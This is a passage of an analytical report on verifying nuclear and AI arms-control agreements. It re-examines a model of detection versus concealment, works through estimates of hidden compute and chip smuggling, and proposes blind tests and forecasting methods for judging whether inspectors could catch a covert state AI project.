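The same shortcut works for the other cases with a fixed rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog use a growth rate of 0.33 for steady AI progress, based partly on the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. For explosive progress they use 1.19, because some AI capabilities have been doubling every seven months.

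They also test a "moonshot", a large early investment in detectors. It adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 more in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the index. The table compares their results with the rule 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years in which concealment leads.

| AI progress | Detector upgrades | Concealment overtakes in year | Rule | R(10) in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
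| Slow | Ordinary | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Steady | Ordinary | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Explosive | Ordinary | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow | Large and early | After year 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Steady | Large and early | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Explosive | Large and early | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The rule works because detection probability falls from near certainty to about 10% over a short period around the crossover. The rule also implies that R(10) can't exceed 0.45 while the rate of attempts is fixed, even if concealment leads for the whole decade. The 0.40 for explosive AI is close to that limit.

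The early investment delays the crossover by about 4.1 years with slow AI, 2.8 years with steady AI and four months with explosive AI. The near-zero risk in the slow case depends on stopping the calculation after ten years. By Allison and Herzog's equation, concealment overtakes detection on this path in year 10.3, although they write that it never does. With no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would reach about 0.21 by year 15, compared with 0.39 without the early investment.

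Allison and Herzog also conclude that when concealment grows quickly, installing an upgrade two years sooner reduces risk more than doubling its size. With explosive AI and ordinary upgrades, moving the first upgrade from year 3 to year 1 helps more than doubling its size, but it delays the crossover by less than two months. With steady AI, installing it earlier makes no real difference because detection is still well ahead in year 3, while doubling its size delays the crossover by about six months.

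### When weak detection invites more attempts

States may be more willing to try if they expect to escape detection. Allison and Herzog therefore run a second set of cases in which the yearly rate of attempts rises with the index:

rate = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

When concealment leads by 40 points, attempts are two and a half times as frequent as before. With a much larger lead, they approach four times the original rate, or one every five years. That increase means two or three more states start secret programmes they would previously have thought too risky.

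With explosive AI, R(10) rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt. With steady AI it rises from 0.26 to 0.36, and with slow AI it stays at 0.17. The published figures don't quite match the published formula, which gives about 1.34 for explosive AI and 0.42 for steady AI.

Early investment helps much more here. With explosive AI, it lowers R(10) by 0.54, from 1.44 to 0.90, compared with only 0.01 when the rate of attempts is fixed. Detection still falls behind, but by fewer points, so fewer states are tempted to cheat. This benefit depends on governments judging the size of the gap, which would be difficult because neither score corresponds to anything they can measure.

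### Why detection might improve in steps

The model treats the two sides differently because Allison and Herzog expect companies to keep improving AI and manufacturing for paying customers, regardless of the effect on nuclear weapons. Detectors have few buyers, and governments have tended to fund major advances in detection after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to broader inspection powers. Agencies began combining more trade and shipping data after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology.

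An inspectorate may take years to adopt a useful tool. Staff must test it, member states may object to what it reveals, and companies may want to protect their secrets. Other constraints listed in the IAEA's workshop summary are limited computing resources, information security and the need to keep people in control of findings.

NET-VISA shows how long this can take. The program uses machine learning to find earthquakes and explosions in readings from the sensors that monitor for nuclear tests. Researchers presented the idea in 2009, and analysts began using its results in 2018. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) described work still under way five years later. The CTBTO, which runs the sensors, now adds the program's findings to its standard lists of events.

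European nuclear inspectors are adopting an AI tool for surveillance video. According to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the tool can cut the number of events inspectors check by hand over six months from 700 to 11. The centre trained the first models quickly on limited data, but testing and validating them with inspectors took much longer.

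So the evidence for slow adoption is stronger than the evidence for slow improvement after adoption. By 2020, NET-VISA was updating many of its settings every week from recent events. If an agreement let inspectors retrain approved software without negotiating each update, detection would improve more smoothly than it does in the model. The IAEA workshop also advised organisations to start with small trials instead of waiting for a perfect tool.

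### Changing the assumptions

Allison and Herzog let AI speed up concealment in three different ways, but inspectors get the same ordinary upgrades in all three. Concealment can reach 120, while detection never exceeds 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with early investment. If AI progress is explosive, concealment must therefore overtake detection eventually. Even if inspectors had all the early upgrades on the first day, this would happen after two years, and R(10) would still be 0.36.

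The result changes a great deal if AI helps both sides equally. Suppose detection starts at 50 but grows at the same explosive rate as concealment, towards the same ceiling:

D(t) = 120 / (1 + 1.4e^(−1.19t))

With the original fixed rate of attempts, R(10) falls from 0.40 to about 0.13. Concealment never overtakes detection, but both approach 120 and end up almost equal, which leaves a detection probability of about 55%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the second half of the decade, when the two are close.

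Small differences between the ceilings then have a large effect on R(10). It is about 0.31 if detection levels off at 108, 10% below the concealment ceiling, and about 0.002 if detection levels off at 132, 10% above it. Nobody knows where either ceiling lies, or whether a single number could describe it.

Slow adoption matters too, even with equal growth and equal ceilings. If detection stayed at 50 for two years before following the same curve, R(10) would be about 0.30 instead of 0.13. Inspectors could tolerate a delay of about one year, because concealment takes that long to grow from 20 to 50 in this case.

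The starting values also favour the inspectors more than the evidence justifies. Allison and Herzog chose the 0.4 in the detection formula to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. But at the starting gap of 30 points, an attempt has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of escaping detection under the formula. International inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, so near-certain detection is hard to defend as a starting point.

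The rate of attempts can be checked against Allison and Herzog's count of two secret programmes that began after 1991 and later came to light. Over 34 years, that is about 0.06 a year, but the count leaves out undiscovered programmes. R(10) is proportional to the rate of attempts, so if attempts were twice as common, every result with a fixed rate would double.

Allison and Herzog report that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk when AI progress is explosive, but this policy claim contradicts the model's equations. In the formula, the floor only sets the maximum chance of a miss, which would fall from 90% to 85%, so the risk would fall by less than 6%. A better chance of accidental discovery would still help, but much less than they suggest.

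In the model, inspectors also have only one chance to detect each attempt, and that chance depends on the index when the attempt begins. The model leaves out later discovery from stored data, false alarms, and the choices about inspections and penalties analyzed in inspection games.

Allison and Herzog (2025) present their model in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* and, in notes for an interactive version, call it a conceptual framework, not a forecast. The model shows that steady improvement in concealment can turn a large detection lead into a large gap within a few years if inspectors don't keep up. Allison and Herzog assume that inspectors won't keep up, without evidence from actual attempts at concealment.

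The Society for Risk Analysis gave the work a Best Paper award for 2025 (Herzog, 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*). There appears to be no published reply or critique as of early December 2026. The closest to an opposing view is an earlier one from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggested that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog respond that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. If Montgomery is right, concealment would improve much more slowly than some AI capabilities, which double every seven months.

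### What applies to AI agreements

As in the model, the number of undetected violations under any agreement depends on how often states try to cheat, how often inspectors miss an attempt, and how long concealment stays ahead of detection. Adoption could realistically be slow if every party must agree to new inspection methods. And as in the nuclear case, commercial progress can unintentionally help cheaters, as more efficient chips and smoother power supplies do.

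Detection would not have the same large starting lead under an AI treaty. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience, while nobody has yet inspected a data centre under such a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden computing capacity determines whether verification succeeds, and they expect this task to be the first to become unworkable as agreements cover smaller amounts of compute. If detection in Allison and Herzog's model started only 10 points ahead instead of 30, slow AI would give an R(10) of 0.38, almost as high as explosive AI gives with the 30-point lead. If concealment started well ahead, R(10) would be about 0.45 at any speed of AI progress.

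A single detection score also describes AI verification poorly, because a cheater would choose whichever channel inspectors cover worst. The rate of 0.05 attempts a year comes from ten states with nuclear expertise, so it is no guide to how often two or three leading AI powers would cheat. Ten years is also long compared with a covert training run of a few months.

Unlike a nuclear treaty, an AI agreement could slow the technology that makes hiding easier. Allison and Herzog conclude that once concealment grows very fast, limits on AI itself or on states' reasons for wanting a bomb would reduce risk more than better detectors would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agreements prevent the spread of systems that could automate restricted research. But inspectors would also want capable AI, so a limit that applied to everyone could slow detection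 as well as concealment.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other, while both continue to accumulate chips. If the country behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited two years, it would have enough chips to catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would then have less than half as long to discover the violation and respond, even if concealment had not improved.

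In Gan's example, deterring this violation requires a 32% chance of discovering it before the country behind catches up. As the time until then shrinks, inspectors have to work faster and monitoring costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost would delay that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement wasn't worth joining from the start. Better concealment that halved what inspectors found for the same money would have the same effect as doubling the cost.

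These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. A 32% chance of detection is enough only because it makes the violation barely unattractive under those payoffs. A country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that thought one undetected violation could be disastrous would demand a much higher chance of detection, and the agreement in Gan's model would become too expensive sooner.

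## How forecasters judge the future balance

Models like Gan's or Allison and Herzog's require estimates of inputs such as how many chips a state could hide and how likely inspectors are to find them. Forecasters have no record of caught and missed projects to count, so they look at similar cases, divide the question into smaller ones, write scenarios and consult experts, then revise their estimates as evidence comes in.

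### Which past cases to count

A forecaster's starting point depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. According to Baker, inspectors missed some secret weapons programmes, but all of those were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The record on state-run doping is much less encouraging, because Russian officials beat the tests for years.

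Counting a rival's chips may be more like counting its weapons. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis based on about a week's work, gives 15% as the median error in intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads. Its author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its compute.

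Chip smuggling is the most direct comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 have as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute and 132 times the smallest project in the RAND scheme. Indictments and news reports point to nearly 300,000, about 45% of the median.

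A forecaster might therefore start by assuming that about 45% of diverted compute leaves public evidence, or only 19% if the true total is at the top of the range. Treaty inspectors could detect more, because they would see sales ledgers that reporters can't. But a government would probably hide its chips more carefully than smugglers trying to make money.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

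The most detailed published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario. In July 2026 it released AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can monitor. Writing a scenario forces forecasters to work out each step, which can expose gaps in a plan. But a scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true in full, and this one assumes that the American government makes good choices throughout.

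Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, sets out its main assumptions in the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). These are that the two countries trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

*Plan A* estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It puts the chance that the true figure lies outside this range at one in five. Alexander applies the 98.5% figure to China's own chips, which makes the tracing sound more accurate than the range implies. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's, close to the 15%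 error in past weapons estimates.

The group also estimates that a chip shortage that left a covert project with a tenth of the compute would make its intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The table extends this estimate to other amounts of compute, assuming that an unrestricted company with a fifth of the world's compute would need one year.

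| Hidden share of world compute | Years needed, low estimate | Years needed, central estimate | Years needed, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 62 | 120 |
| 1.4% | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

A state that owned a third of the world's chips and hid 15% of them would be in the last row. On these assumptions, a covert project needs more than a decade only if it has less than about 1% of the world's compute. The rule may also not hold for reductions far from the tenfold one it describes.

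To succeed, a covert project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to matter. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario. Each chance depends on the project's size, so forecasters can go wrong if they average each one across sizes before multiplying them. For example, a small project might have an 80% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of being fast enough, while a large one might have a 10% chance of staying hidden and an 80% chance of being fast enough. Either project would then have an 8% chance of success, but averaging first would give 45% for each step and about 20% for both.

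Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by averaging over the routes a cheater might take, because a cheater will pick the route with the weakest check. If inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a hidden building, a 60% chance of noticing forged chip records and a 40% chance of recognising disguised training, the forecast chance of detection should be closer to 40% than to the average of 60%.

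One reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. That is a reason for China to sign, but not much of a reason to cheat, since the agreement would slow the United States just as much if China complied, and could end if its cheating were discovered.

Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and *Plan A* describes the group's remaining uncertainty as substantial.

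### Judgements without numbers

Most other forecasts are in words, without probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* judges that its proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Baker and colleagues at RAND gave no overall probability for their six layers either.

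*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions will be more robust. An agreement that inspectors could verify under those assumptions should also work in easier conditions. But agreements that fail this test might work too, so the method is better for finding safe options than for predicting the most likely outcome.

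AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is the most confident of the optimistic forecasts. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and telemetry. It argues that this would require no new technology and would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide.

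No published survey appears to ask experts how likely inspectors are to detect a covert AI project. The closest work is a set of interviews that OpenAI staff conducted with senior national security figures, reported in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). The interviews covered AI's effects on security in general, and no interviewee was confident of predicting them. A survey on covert projects would show how far experts disagree, but averaging their guesses would not replace test results.

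| Source | Forecast | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Less than a 10% chance that a covert project stays hidden and progresses fast enough | Numerical, for one scenario |
| *Plan A* | China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute without unambiguous evidence | Numerical, 80% interval |
| Epoch AI | Smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China | Numerical, 90% interval, about the past |
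| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Sufficient today, but AI advances could weaken it | Verbal |
| Baker and colleagues | Plausible answers to known tactics, but weak technical layers for now | Verbal |
| AI Frontiers | Unapproved training would be extremely difficult to hide | Verbal |

Forecasts expressed in words are hard to use because readers can interpret them very differently. "Extremely difficult to hide" could mean a detection probability of 70% or 99%, and an inspection that finds nothing is much stronger evidence of compliance at 99%.

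### What to conclude when no alarm sounds

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. Inspectors then run a check that detects 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of compliant rivals. The check raises no alarm. Out of 1,000 rivals judged this likely to cheat, 100 would be cheating and 900 complying. The check would miss 20 of the cheaters and clear 891 of the compliant rivals. The chance that a rival with no alarm is cheating is 20 out of 911, or about 2%.

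If better disguises cut the detection probability to 40%, the check would miss 60 cheaters. The chance of cheating would then fall only to 60 out of 951, or about 6%.

| Result of the check | 80% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| No alarm in two independent checks | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Alarm | 90% | 82% |

Disguise makes an alarm only slightly different as evidence of cheating, but it makes the absence of an alarm much weaker evidence of compliance. The second row assumes that the checks are independent. If a disguise that works once always works, the chance of cheating stays at about 6% no matter how many more years pass without an alarm.

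The government also has to estimate the detection probability. If it thinks 80% and 40% are equally likely, it should use the average, 60%, for a single check, which leaves a 4% chance of cheating if the check finds nothing. A new report of a successful disguise should lower the government's estimate and make it more suspicious of its rival, even though the rival has done nothing new.

Forecasters also change their views in response to arguments. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* originally concluded that it was unclear whether governments could install effective monitoring at short notice. After more thought and conversations, its author added a note that this was feasible and that developers would probably build some prototypes within months. A working prototype that survived an attack would be stronger evidence than arguments.

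### Whether the cheater's problem is hardware or secrecy

Much of the optimism about detection comes from the hardware a covert project needs. AI Frontiers is confident that chip accounting would work, because few companies make AI chips and chip production is hard to hide. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a cheater loses if inspectors catch it once.

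Geist, by contrast, thinks information is the bottleneck, and the flood of fakes that Mulligan expects would make it a tighter one.

The smuggling estimates support this view. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, even though AI chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. An agreement that gave inspectors access to the manufacturers' ledgers should narrow that range considerably. If inspectors had full access and still couldn't count a country's chips to within 10% or so, it would be hard to keep believing that they can catch cheaters by tracking hardware.

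### Whether a covert project could outgrow its inspectors

The monitored projects in Plan A have nearly all the chips, so inspectors should be able to use more AI than a cheater can. If inspectors received 1% of the lawful compute, and a cheater with 1.4% of the world's total used a tenth of it on concealment, the inspectors would have about seven times as much compute for detection as the cheater had for concealment.

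That advantage may matter less than it seems. Astral Codex Ten explains that everyone would have access to the permitted models, so a cheater could use them to plan its concealment. The cheater could also do much of the planning before the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart go further in their doubts about superintelligent AI.

The danger grows if an agreement stops lawful AI from improving. Suppose the inspectors' models are ahead by six months of progress at an unrestricted company's pace. A covert project with 1.4% of the world's compute would catch up in about four years, by the central estimate in the earlier table. It would catch up at once if it stole the best lawful model. *Plan A* lists whether countries can prevent such theft among the questions that need more research.

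In Plan A, the two countries avoid a long early freeze by raising the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s. They rely mainly on adding compute and limit improvements in algorithms, because algorithms, unlike compute, can leak to a covert project. A reader asked what would stop the covert project from rediscovering the restricted algorithms.

Tom Davidson objects that the plan's extra chips are "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use them for the research the agreement had prevented if it collapsed. The group acknowledges that a version that limited compute instead would be easier to enforce. That version would also leave inspectors with less compute.

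Even Alexander expects monitoring to fail eventually, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, any country could hide enough computers to train one. Alexander thinks that could happen within a few decades, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

### How quickly inspectors could be ready

Better tools help only if inspectors use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a slow institution to someone offered a feast while their jaw is wired shut.

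Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, which would bring a century of progress by 2040. Inspectors who took five years to approve each new tool would then be using methods 50 years out of date at today's rate of progress. A cheater could also be slow to adapt, since it can't easily move a large data centre once better sensors appear.

The plan in AI Frontiers would avoid the problem of slow adoption by using tools that companies already have. Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so inspectors could start by reading those. This would work well inside known companies, but a secret government team would keep no logs that inspectors could see, so finding it would still depend on tracking chips.

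Forecasts of AI progress suggest how much time there is to prepare. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for data centres to take one to two years, so a two-year programme that started now would finish in December 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says above 50%, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says about 20%. Without a slowdown, those are also roughly the chances that the two-year programme would finish too late.

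Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to fully automating AI research and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of chips and data. If Erdil is right, inspectors have more time, and a covert project short of chips would struggle to make up for the shortage with better software.

The AI Futures Project's timelines update of November 10 suggests there is even less time. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, in which case even a one-year programme might come too late. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement starts during an intelligence explosion. If it starts earlier, the author thinks the strictest monitoring would probably give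 governments at least a year to develop something better.

Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. On Kokotajlo's timeline, an AI inspectorate might have time to build only the first, weak version of its verification system.

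### Questions that tests could settle

Forecasters could make these disagreements easier to resolve by agreeing on tests and writing down their predictions first. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Question | Result that favours inspectors | Result that favours cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| What share of training disguised by AI agents do detectors catch in a blind test, with 1% false alarms? | At least 80%, and disguise slows training by half or more | At most 40%, and disguise slows training by less than 10% |
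| Do detectors get better at catching new disguises after ten rounds of retraining? | Detection keeps rising | Detection stays flat or falls |
| Can auditors tell when a company hides 5% of its chips as an exercise? | Yes, in at least eight exercises out of ten | No, in more than half |
| Can searchers find every data centre above 5 megawatts in a test region? | They miss fewer than one in ten | They miss more than half |
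| How long do inspectors take to install an approved software update at every site? | Less than three months | More than a year |
| Will American and Chinese inspectors complete a joint trial at a working data centre before 2029? | Yes | No |

In a blind test, the inspectors would not know which runs contained training, how many did, or what disguises the AI agents had chosen. A fairly small test could distinguish the 80% and 40% detection probabilities in the earlier example. With 20 disguised runs, the better detector should flag about 16 and the worse one about eight. If the organisers took 13 or more flagged runs as the sign of the better detector, they would misjudge the better detector about 3% of the time and the worse one about 2%.

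Measuring false alarms takes more work, because about 300 lawful runs would have to pass without an alarm before the organisers could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%. Those runs should include the lawful jobs that look most like training.

The organisers could score each forecaster by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened would score 0.04, while someone who gave 30% would score 0.49. Separating skill from luck would take dozens of questions.

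A single blind test would also go out of date as AI improved. If the organisers repeated it with each new generation of models, giving both sides the same models and amount of compute, the trend would show which side was gaining more from AI. They could publish the detection rates and the cost of each disguise, but would have to keep the disguises secret.
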